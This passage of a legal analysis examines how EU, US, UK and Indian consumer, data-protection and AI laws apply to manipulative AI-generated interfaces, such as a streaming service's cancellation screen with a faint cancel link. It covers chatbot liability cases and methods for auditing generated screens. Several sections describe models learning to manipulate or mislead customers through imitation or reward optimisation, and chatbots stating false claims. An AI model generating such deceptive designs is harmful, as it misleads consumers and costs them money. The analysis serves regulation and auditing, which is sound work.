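The European Union has no law specifically for generated interfaces, but four general laws could apply to the streaming service's cancellation screen. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries such as social networks, and the AI Act covers AI systems. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive.

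### One misled customer is enough

The directive is probably the most useful of the four against a manipulative cancellation screen. It bans unfair practices before, during and after a sale, and it applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a "general safety net". The directive protects the decision to keep or end a contract, so it covers cancellation screens.

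A screen can be unfair in three ways:

- It is misleading if it gives false information or leaves out facts that the customer needs.
- It is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Authorities take into account any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract.
- It can also be unfair if the business falls short of "professional diligence", the care that consumers can reasonably expect from it, and the screen distorts their decisions.

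In each case, the practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, without requiring anyone to show an effect on consumers.

A company can break EU law on misleading practices without intending to mislead anyone. The streaming example resembles *UPC Magyarország*, a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015. A Hungarian cable television customer wanted to end his subscription on the last day he had paid for, and asked the company which day that was. The company gave him a date a few days too early, then billed him up to the correct one. It argued that it had made an isolated mistake. The Court held that wrong information can be a misleading practice even if only one consumer receives it, and that whether the company had meant to mislead him was irrelevant.

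A generated screen that states the wrong end date to one customer is therefore in roughly the same legal position as that company's reply. A grey cancel link is harder to challenge because it states nothing false. An authority would have to argue that the link hides necessary information, obstructs the customer or falls short of professional diligence.

Authorities have used the directive against obstruction before. After consumer groups complained, the Commission and national authorities examined the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, which had complicated menus, confusing choices and repeated nudging. In July 2022 Amazon agreed to let EU customers cancel in two clicks with a clear and prominent button. The company changed its screens without being fined, so the case did not produce a ruling on how faint a button may be.

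### Who is the average consumer of a screen made for one person?

The Court describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a service could argue that such a person would find the grey link. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about loans sold together with insurance, the Court held that cognitive biases may still impair the average consumer's decisions. This makes it easier to argue that an attentive customer can miss a link when the design draws attention away from it.

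Courts can apply this standard without statistics, using their own judgment to decide how a typical consumer would react. This helps courts assess generated interfaces, since a screen that appears only once has no acceptance rate.

If a practice targets a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group. They also consider the average member of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the business could reasonably have foreseen the effect on that group. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive even allows the benchmark to be a single person, if the practice was highly personalised to them.

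That guidance does not bind courts, and there are reasonable arguments for both benchmarks. The average-consumer benchmark exists partly so that a business can know in advance what is lawful, which would be difficult if any customer's unusual reaction could make a screen illegal. But a service that uses a customer's history to choose a screen has better grounds for predicting that customer's reaction than anyone else's. The individual benchmark therefore seems fairer when the model adapted the screen to the customer than when it only responded to the request "cancel my subscription".

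It is also unclear whether customers in a hurry count as vulnerable in law. The legal definition lists infirmity, age and credulity, though the 2021 guidance treats that list as open to other circumstances. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends changing the definition of the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence.

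### A ban that describes the screen but may not apply to it

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers how online platforms design, organise and operate their interfaces. An interface must not deceive or manipulate users, or do anything else that materially undermines their ability to decide freely and with good information. The word "operate" matters because a platform that lets a model compose its screens is still operating the interface, even if nobody designed a particular screen.

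Recital 67, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes dark patterns as practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect". Although recitals create no duties themselves, courts use them to interpret the articles, so a design that distorts choice by accident can break Article 25.

Article 25, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission issue guidelines on three practices in particular: giving some choices more prominence, asking people again after they have chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The first and third closely match the bad cancellation screen, but the article probably does not apply to it.

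One reason is that the article covers only online platforms, meaning services that store information from their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and video-sharing sites. It does not cover a service that streams films it has licensed, however large that service is.

The other reason is Article 25(2), which excludes practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. On a broad reading, this excludes everything within the scope of those laws, which would include nearly any screen that sells a consumer something or keeps them paying. On a narrow reading, it excludes only what those laws prohibit. Recital 67 lists making cancellation harder among its examples, which would be odd if Article 25 never applied to cancellation. Even on the broad reading, Article 25 would still apply to some cases, such as a business customer trying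 to leave a marketplace, because the directive protects only consumers.

The main enforcement cases don't settle this, since they concern decisions other than buying or cancelling:

- In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its blue checkmark. Anyone could pay to be "verified" without X meaningfully checking who they were, which made it hard for users to judge whether an account was authentic. The fine also covered failures in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data.
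- In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta. It said that Facebook and Instagram used unnecessary steps and dark patterns in the process for reporting illegal content, which could discourage people from finishing a report.
- In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. This relied on the duty of very large services to assess and reduce risks, and not on Article 25.

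The company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides. None of the three cases concerned screens generated by an AI model.

### Does the Act cover ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with the designation, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

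This designation does not make ChatGPT subject to Article 25, which applies only to online platforms. Parts of ChatGPT might still qualify as a platform, such as a public directory of apps from outside developers. But when the model composes a comparison table for one person, no user has supplied the table and the public never sees it. Article 25, the most precise EU ban on manipulative interfaces, therefore probably does not cover the interfaces generated in ChatGPT or, for the same reason, those in Google Search.

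Very large search engines must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the design and functioning of their services. The recitals in the final text from the Council of the EU (2022) include effects on consumer protection among these risks, and also mention interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" exploit the weaknesses of minors. Google Search has had these duties since 2023. The TikTok finding suggests that the Commission is willing to treat interface design as a systemic risk.

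It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat function doesn't always search the web and the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If that is right, the assessment should include Intelligent UI, whose buttons and forms can appear in any answer.

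Even then, the duty is to manage risks across the service, and it would not automatically make an individual screen illegal. A model that often hides the option to decline would be a plausible systemic risk, but one faint link in one conversation would not. The Act also requires independent audits and gives researchers access to data, which could help tell these cases apart.

### What does "purposefully" mean for a machine?

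Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can apply to any AI system, so it does not matter whether the streaming service is a platform. But an authority has to establish four things:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
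2. **Objective or effect.** The aim or the result is to distort someone's behaviour.
3. **Material distortion.** The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The second requirement suggests that intent is unnecessary, since an effect is enough, as the wording in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* shows. But the first seems to make intent relevant. A grey link is hardly subliminal, because people can see it if they look, so to meet the first requirement, the service's screen would have to count as "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive.

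The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the AI Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" to include techniques that objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They accept that a system may learn to manipulate people although nobody intended it to, for example from training data that contains many manipulative techniques, or from human feedback that manipulation can "game". A generated interface could become manipulative through the same two causes, imitation and optimisation.

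A recital in the Act supports part of this interpretation by stating that the provider or the business using the system need not intend significant harm. But intending harm is different from choosing a manipulative technique. A defence lawyer could argue that "purposefully" must add something to the first requirement, so a person has to choose the technique, even if nobody intends the harm. On that reading, the ban would not cover a grey link copied from the web, and a link that a bandit algorithm kept because it retained customers would be a borderline case.

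The guidelines are non-binding, as Freshfields notes, so the Court of Justice will give the final interpretation. EPRS (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing, contrasts the AI Act with the Digital Services Act on this point, because authorities must interpret terms such as "purposefully" case by case.

Article 5(1)(b), a neighbouring ban, does not contain the word and so avoids the problem. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It could apply if a model learned to show the grey link mainly to elderly people or people in debt, but the listed vulnerabilities do not include being in a hurry.

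For an ordinary subscription, significant harm is probably harder to prove than "purposefully". The guidelines include financial harm, but an unwanted monthly charge of €12 is small and can be refunded. If the same screen kept 100,000 customers subscribed for an unwanted month, they would lose €1.2 million in total. The article mentions harm to a group, so an authority could argue that the total counts. The provider would reply that many small losses do not add up to a significant harm for anyone. The authority's argument would be much easier to make if the generated interface were selling high-interest loans.

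### Consent on a screen that has disappeared

The GDPR applies when a screen asks for or uses personal data. If a company relies on consent, the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must actively agree. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box did not count as consent. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

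A design can therefore make consent invalid whether or not anyone meant it to. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, describes such designs in its Guidelines 03/2022, finalised in February 2023. The guidelines concern social media, but the rules they interpret apply to every company that handles personal data. The Board sorts the designs into six groups: overloading people with requests or information, leading them to skip over privacy choices, stirring their emotions or using visual nudges, obstructing them, being inconsistent, and leaving them uninformed. The third group includes "Hidden in plain sight", a visual style that steers people away from the more private option. A faint "Decline" link on a generated consent screen would fit that description.

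Regulators have fined companies for designs of this kind. In September 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million for several failures in how it handled children's data. After the Board intervened, the decision also found two pop-ups unfair. One had a bold, dark "Post Now" button next to a lighter cancel button, which nudged children towards posting publicly. This design is very similar to the one with the grey cancel link, though the children's age made the case against TikTok stronger.

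France's CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook in January 2022, because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The CNIL relied on French rules about cookies, which use the GDPR's standard of consent. It reasoned that making refusal more complicated discourages people from refusing and so interferes with their freedom to consent.

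A company must also be able to demonstrate that someone consented. When an interface is generated at runtime, a record that a customer clicked "Accept" on 3 December proves little unless the company saved the screen or can reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, it might be unable to rely on the consent even if the screen was fair.

The GDPR also applies when a service uses personal data to decide which screen someone sees. If the model shows the grey link to people who have abandoned forms before, the service has used their data against them. The GDPR requires data processing to be fair and to have a legal basis. The service would probably claim a legitimate interest in keeping customers, but a regulator would have a good argument that the customers' interests outweigh it. The rules on consent don't help a customer who stays by mistake, because clicking "Keep my plan" is not consent to data processing.

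The Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* in 2023 that a regulator must show a company acted at least negligently before fining it. A company that never checks the consent screens its model generates would find it hard to deny negligence.

### The cancellation screen, feature by feature

Article 25 probably wouldn't cover the streaming service, since it isn't a platform, and the AI Act probably wouldn't forbid what it does, since each customer loses only a little money. The table therefore compares the other two laws.

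| Feature of the generated screen | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Small grey cancel link under a large "Keep my plan" button | Unfair if it is likely to make the average customer stay | Does not cover the link itself |
| Discount timer that restarts when the page reloads | Misleading, because the deadline is false | Does not cover it |
| Offer to "pause" that omits when charges restart | Misleading omission | Does not cover it |
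| Survey whose answers the service uses for advertising without telling the customer | Possibly a misleading omission | Breaks the duty to inform people, and any consent is invalid |
| Grey link that mainly goes to people who have abandoned forms before | A stronger case if courts accept the individual as the benchmark | Possibly an unfair use of personal data |

Intent can still matter under the wording of a particular rule, as the timer shows. The blacklist bans false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, made "in order to elicit an immediate decision". If a model copied the timer from other shops, a service might argue that nobody added it for that purpose. The service would probably still be breaking the law, because a false deadline is also misleading under the ordinary rules, which apply regardless of purpose. Under those rules, the authority would have to show that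 the timer was likely to affect the average consumer, which should not be difficult for a discount that seems about to expire.

The grey link is the least certain of the first three. An authority could cite Zac and colleagues' experiment with a grey "Reject" button, and the service could cite *SusBench*, which found no effect from prominence alone. Neither study tested a cancellation page, and a court could reasonably decide either way on a pale but readable link.

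Since June 2026, EU law has also required businesses that sell to consumers through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled online function for withdrawing from the contract. This requirement applies only during the legal withdrawal period, usually 14 days, so a customer who wants to cancel a subscription after two years still depends on the general rules above.

### What would the Digital Fairness Act change?

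The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to agree their positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of reactions from researchers, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write that all the rules would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

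Article 10 would ban any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every business with an online interface, including the streaming service. It would not require intent, and an authority could act on a screen that is likely to mislead people without first finding someone who lost money.

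A new part of the blacklist would ban certain designs in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports ten such designs, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add others without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital services. The power could be useful if models develop unlisted tricks, though somebody would still have to notice a design before the Commission could ban it.

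The rules on subscriptions would affect the cancellation screen most directly. Stanciuc describes a termination button for every online subscription, cancellation in a few clicks, reminders before renewal and a right to reach a human. Free trials would become paid plans only if the customer actively agreed. Busch would have liked the same protection for trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro.

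The button would work much like the fixed cancellation page recommended earlier. A service might still put a generated page of discounts between the button and the cancellation. Article 29 is aimed at such evasion. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules on digital fairness.

Fines could also be larger. The Commission itself could impose up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites an official estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

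The proposal may also make it unclear which law applies to online platforms. According to the European Commission, references to the 2005 directive in other laws would become references to the new Act. Article 25(2) of the Digital Services Act would then exclude practices that the new Act covers. But Busch and colleagues report that the Digital Services Act is meant to take precedence wherever the two overlap. Read literally, each law would defer to the other on an online platform's consumer screens. Parliament and the Council have time to fix this conflict, which would not affect the streaming service.

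The proposal is more cautious about personalisation. Its test for vulnerability would include a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That might cover someone cancelling a subscription after a death in the family, but probably not someone about to miss a train. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits that ban.

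Article 13 would restrict personalised prices, which matters if a model offers each customer who tries to leave a different discount. The ban would apply only if the price is reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Businesses would not have to collect more data to establish this. Suppose the streaming service's model learns to make its worst offers to people who struggle with numbers, using signs in their behaviour that no employee has looked at. The service could say it did not know these customers were vulnerable, and Article 13 might not apply. An authority would then have to rely on Article 10 and show that the screen itself was likely to manipulate them.

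## What do other countries' laws say, and who is liable?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, as in the EU, an authority can usually act against a manipulative screen without proving that anyone meant it to manipulate. The wording of India's rules is less clear on whether intent must be proved. Intent and knowledge matter more when an authority wants to impose a penalty. None of these countries has a law specifically for manipulative AI-generated interfaces, so courts would have to apply more general rules.

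### Deception and unfairness in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a screen can break the law under either one.

The FTC (2016) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do. This test comes from the FTC's 1983 policy statement. It covers omissions as well as false claims, so it would apply to a countdown that restarts and to a "pause" offer that leaves out when charges resume. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone.

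A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test doesn't require intent either, and it suits the grey cancel link better than the deception test does. The streaming service would probably reply that customers can avoid the charge by looking at the page carefully. It would have more trouble arguing that the harm is too small, because the FTC's statement on unfairness makes consumer injury the main concern and the agency accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Whether such harm can also be enough under the EU's AI Act is still an open question.

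### Amazon Prime and the law on subscriptions

Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) in 2010. It applies to online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged, such as a subscription that renews until the customer cancels. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), ROSCA requires sellers to disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide simple ways to stop the charges.

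None of these duties depends on the seller's purpose, so a cancellation page could violate the third even if a model generated its layout. But the Act doesn't define "simple", and a company could argue that one faint link is still simple to use. To get civil penalties, the FTC has to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances imply it knew. If a company's own logs record people repeatedly trying and failing to cancel, it would find it hard to deny knowing about the obstacle.

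The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 under Section 5 and ROSCA. It alleged that Amazon had used manipulative designs to enrol people in Prime, its paid membership, and had deliberately made cancellation complicated. According to the complaint, Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. On 17 September 2025 the court denied Amazon's request for judgment without a trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The court also ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms.

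Amazon settled eight days later, on the second day of the jury trial. It agreed to a $1 billion civil penalty, up to $1.5 billion in refunds and detailed rules for its screens (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law. The jury never decided whether the cancellation process was simple enough, so the case is more a warning about cost than a precedent on design. The name "Iliad" was useful evidence that people at Amazon knew what the process was like. A company that lets a model compose the page may have no such evidence, which would make a penalty harder to justify but would not make the page lawful.

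### No federal cancellation rule yet

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court objected only to the procedure, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). In March 2026 the FTC started again by requesting comments, including on whether a new rule was necessary, but it did not offer a draft (Regulatory Oversight, 2026, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed a new rule.

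The FTC still brings cases under the older laws. In October 2026 it joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, partly over how the retailer disclosed ways to cancel automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). Some states and cities have their own rules. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required cancelling to be as easy as joining (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

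California's privacy law has the American definition that best fits a generated interface. It defines a dark pattern as an interface whose design has the "substantial effect" of undermining people's autonomy, decisions or choices. The state's regulations make the effect decisive and treat the company's intent as only one factor. An interface nobody meant to be manipulative may still count if the company knows about the effect and doesn't fix it. The definition mainly determines whether someone has validly consented to the use of personal data, so it would cover a faint "Decline" link on a consent screen but not a faint link for cancelling a subscription. When a customer tries to cancel, California's automatic renewal law lets the company show a discount first only if a prominent "click to cancel" button, or something similar, stays on the screen beside it.

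A model could also offer each departing customer a different price. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies could be breaking the FTC Act if they personalise prices without disclosing that they do so and what types of data they use. The FTC's chairman said that shoppers expect to see the same price as everyone else (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). Unlike the proposed EU ban, this policy would apply whether or not the company knows that a customer is vulnerable, but the disclosure would help only customers who notice and understand it.

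### The United Kingdom and India

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British version of the EU directive in April 2025. It kept the main tests, which depend on a practice's likely effect on the average consumer, not its purpose. But the Act lists "the circumstances they are in" among the reasons a group may be vulnerable, which could cover customers in a hurry more easily than the EU definition. The Competition and Markets Authority can now find that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Intent matters for one of the criminal offences, since falling short of professional diligence is a crime only if a business does so knowingly or recklessly. A separate chapter on subscriptions, which takes effect later, requires companies to let customers leave without unnecessary steps.

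India's consumer protection authority issued guidelines on dark patterns in November 2023. They define these as practices "designed to mislead or trick users" into doing something they did not originally want to do, so a company could argue that nobody designed a generated screen for that purpose. But the guidelines also list 13 specific practices and describe most of them by what happens on the screen. "Subscription trap" includes hiding the option to cancel. One example of "interface interference" is a light-coloured "No" in a pop-up that offers something for sale, almost the same design as the grey link. The examples are only guidance, but they give an Indian regulator a more specific starting point than the general tests in Britain or the United States.

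### Can a company blame its chatbot?

In cases about false text, courts have mostly answered no. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of getting the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

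In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, and the tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

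A German ruling of 12 May 2026 goes further, under an unfair-practices law much like the EU directive. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, had falsely told users that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on the answer, and that an outside contractor had built it and trained it using only accurate material from the website. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still treated the answers as the company's own conduct. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as proof that the company had enough control all along.

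The court relied on an earlier case about software that assembled contracts from passages written by people. The court recognised that a chatbot might not work from prewritten passages, but saw no important legal difference. By the same reasoning, the streaming service would be responsible for a screen whether a model builds it from a component catalogue or writes it in free code. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

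On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews are newly worded text, they contained claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. A Hamburg court has also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public statement, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). But another German court left open whether AI summaries count as Google's own statements, according to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

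These rulings should also apply to a generated screen that states the wrong end date. A grey link is a harder case, because a court would first have to find the layout unlawful. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a manipulative layout that a model generated.

### Provider, operator or seller?

The operator is the obvious one to sue because it charges the customer's card, chose retention as the goal and can change the system prompt. Aesthetify could not pass responsibility to its contractor, and the streaming service probably could not pass it to its model supplier. The service might recover some of the cost from the supplier, depending on their contract.

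A provider that only supplies the model is further from the customer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an American appeals court held a company liable for cheques that fraudsters created with its software, partly because the harm was predictable. This could support a case against a provider that knows its model often hides cancel links. But in December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, after concluding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements. A model provider's responsibility would arguably be greater than Rytr's, because Rytr's users asked for reviews, while an operator may get a grey cancel link without asking for one. Product liability claims may not help much, since the EU's new rules cover software but not purely financial losses such as an unwanted subscription.

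In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both provider and operator. If a ChatGPT comparison table labels a coat "Only 2 left", and that claim came from neither the seller nor its product data, the claim would be OpenAI's own under the Munich court's reasoning. The seller would be hard to hold liable unless it had supplied the claim, paid for the placement, or learned of the error and kept benefiting from it. If the table described the coat wrongly, the seller could even be a victim, like the publisher in the Munich case.

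A seller that makes the offer has duties of its own. For example, a shop's generated checkout might offer another company's insurance after a purchase. Under ROSCA, the insurer must disclose its terms and get the full card number from the customer again, and the shop may not pass the number on. These rules apply whether or not the layout was manipulative.

### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines create cases in which nobody is responsible. His argument goes roughly like this:

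1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does, and it would be unjust to hold someone responsible anyway.

A bandit algorithm comes close to the machines Matthias had in mind, since no employee needs to pick the winner.

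Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether such a gap appears depends on human choices and not on the technology alone. At the streaming service, somebody decided to count retained subscribers, to use data from old cancellation pages and to publish the winning screen without reviewing it. None of these was a decision to make the link grey, but people can be responsible for a harm without predicting its exact form. For example, a restaurant that never checks its fridge is responsible if a customer falls ill as a result. Someone who rewards a model for preventing cancellations can foresee that some of its screens will make cancelling harder.

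This reply is less convincing for a small gym that uses a ready-made tool. If the gym asks for a simple sign-up form and the tool adds a pre-ticked newsletter box, the gym made no choice that pointed towards manipulation. The provider may also have tested the tool with reasonable care, in which case nobody may deserve much blame.

The gym would still have to correct the form. Courts have mostly followed the reply to Matthias on who must put things right, and the Hamm court went further by making the operator answer for the output without first finding that the operator had been careless. California wrote part of this into law in 2025 with AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability,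 or argue that someone else was at fault, so an operator and a provider could blame each other.

Matthias's concern has more force for punishment. American civil penalties require knowledge, and the Hamm court threatened fines of up to €250,000 only for culpable breaches of its order. It seems sensible to treat refunds and fines differently. A customer who paid for an unwanted month should get the money back however the screen was generated, but a fine is fairer when the company knew about the problem or should have looked for it.

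### Proving what was on the screen

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Aesthetify admitted what its chatbot had said. In the Amazon case, the FTC could point to pages that huge numbers of people had seen. But a customer who misses a grey link on a generated page has no reason to save the page, and may discover the problem only when the next charge arrives. By then, there may be no copy of the page unless the operator kept one.

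Courts can sometimes hold missing evidence against a company. Air Canada did not show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court might treat a missing cancellation screen the same way, but only if the company has no good explanation for not producing it. An operator could say that it never stored its screens and that no law required it to. The customer would probably also need some other sign of a problem, such as similar complaints or test screens made with the same system prompt.

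Writing an order that stops the practice would also be difficult. The Hamm order bans three descriptions of the doctors, as they appeared in an attached chat record. German courts extend such orders to later conduct that is essentially the same. That is fairly easy to judge for a false job title, but if the streaming service's next page has a different layout and a slightly darker link, the two sides could argue for months about whether it is the same practice.

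## How can an auditor check screens that never appear the same way twice?

A customer's screenshot shows what the model produced once. An auditor checking whether the streaming service hides its cancel link has to find out how often the model hides it, and from which customers. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such an audit of live generated interfaces. The methods that could work come from audits of fixed websites, social media feeds and code that models wrote at design time.

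### Why a crawl is not enough

The 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues depended heavily on pages staying the same. It had five steps:

1. A crawler searched 19,455 popular English-language shopping sites and found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of them.
2. A second crawler chose options such as a size, put the product in the cart and tried to check out. In a test on 100 pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.
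3. It saved each page's code, a screenshot whenever the page changed, and the traffic between the browser and the servers.
4. Software split the pages into about 13 million pieces of text, removed duplicates and grouped the rest by wording. The researchers then looked through 10,277 groups for manipulative designs.
5. The crawler went back to sites with countdowns and similar messages every four hours for five days, to help show which were false.

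The crawler visited each shop as a new visitor, with no subscription to cancel and no history that a model could use to generate a screen. The fourth step relied on shops repeating each other's wording, because the researchers ignored words that appeared in fewer than 100 pieces of text. A model can word a warning about what customers will lose differently for each of them, so this step could miss it. The fifth step required the same page to appear again on a later visit. If a generated interface shows a new deadline on the second visit, the timer may have restarted, or the model may have generated a new offer.

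The researchers also caught some fake messages by reading the code. For example, some shops used a random-number generator to produce the number of people "currently viewing" a product. But the researchers set aside messages that came from a shop's server, because they couldn't see how the server produced them. A generated interface usually comes entirely from a server, so an auditor can't see how any of it was produced.

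An auditor has to examine the range of screens that a system produces for a stated request, customer type, device, system prompt and model version. The result is a set of rates. For example, a faint cancel link might appear on 1% of all cancellation screens but on 10% of those shown to customers who have abandoned a form. Each item in the sample should be a complete run from the request to the confirmation, much as Sun and colleagues recommend for audits of fixed websites.

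### How many screens are enough?

Suppose a design appears on a share *p* of screens. The chance that *n* independent screens all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table applies this to a design that appears on 1 in 1,000 screens overall, and to one that appears on 10% of the screens shown to 2% of users and on nobody else's.

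| What the auditor samples | Share of screens with the design | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| All users, when the design is on 1 in 1,000 screens | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| All users, when only the 2% group sees the design | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Only the 2% group | 10% | 29 |
| A guessed group in which one person in ten belongs to the 2% group | 1% | 299 |

Knowing the right group reduces the work by a factor of about 50. If a month's subscription for each test account costs €12, the accounts cost about €350 in total instead of €18,000.

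These numbers hold only if the system stays the same during the audit, the sample resembles what real customers see, and the auditor recognises the design every time. An auditor who recognises it only half the time needs about twice as many screens. The screens also have to be independent, because 29 screens from one account mostly show how the system treats that customer. Repeated visits can also change the result, because an auditor who opens the cancellation page 29 times and leaves each time will look like a customer who abandons forms. Each test therefore needs a fresh or reset account.

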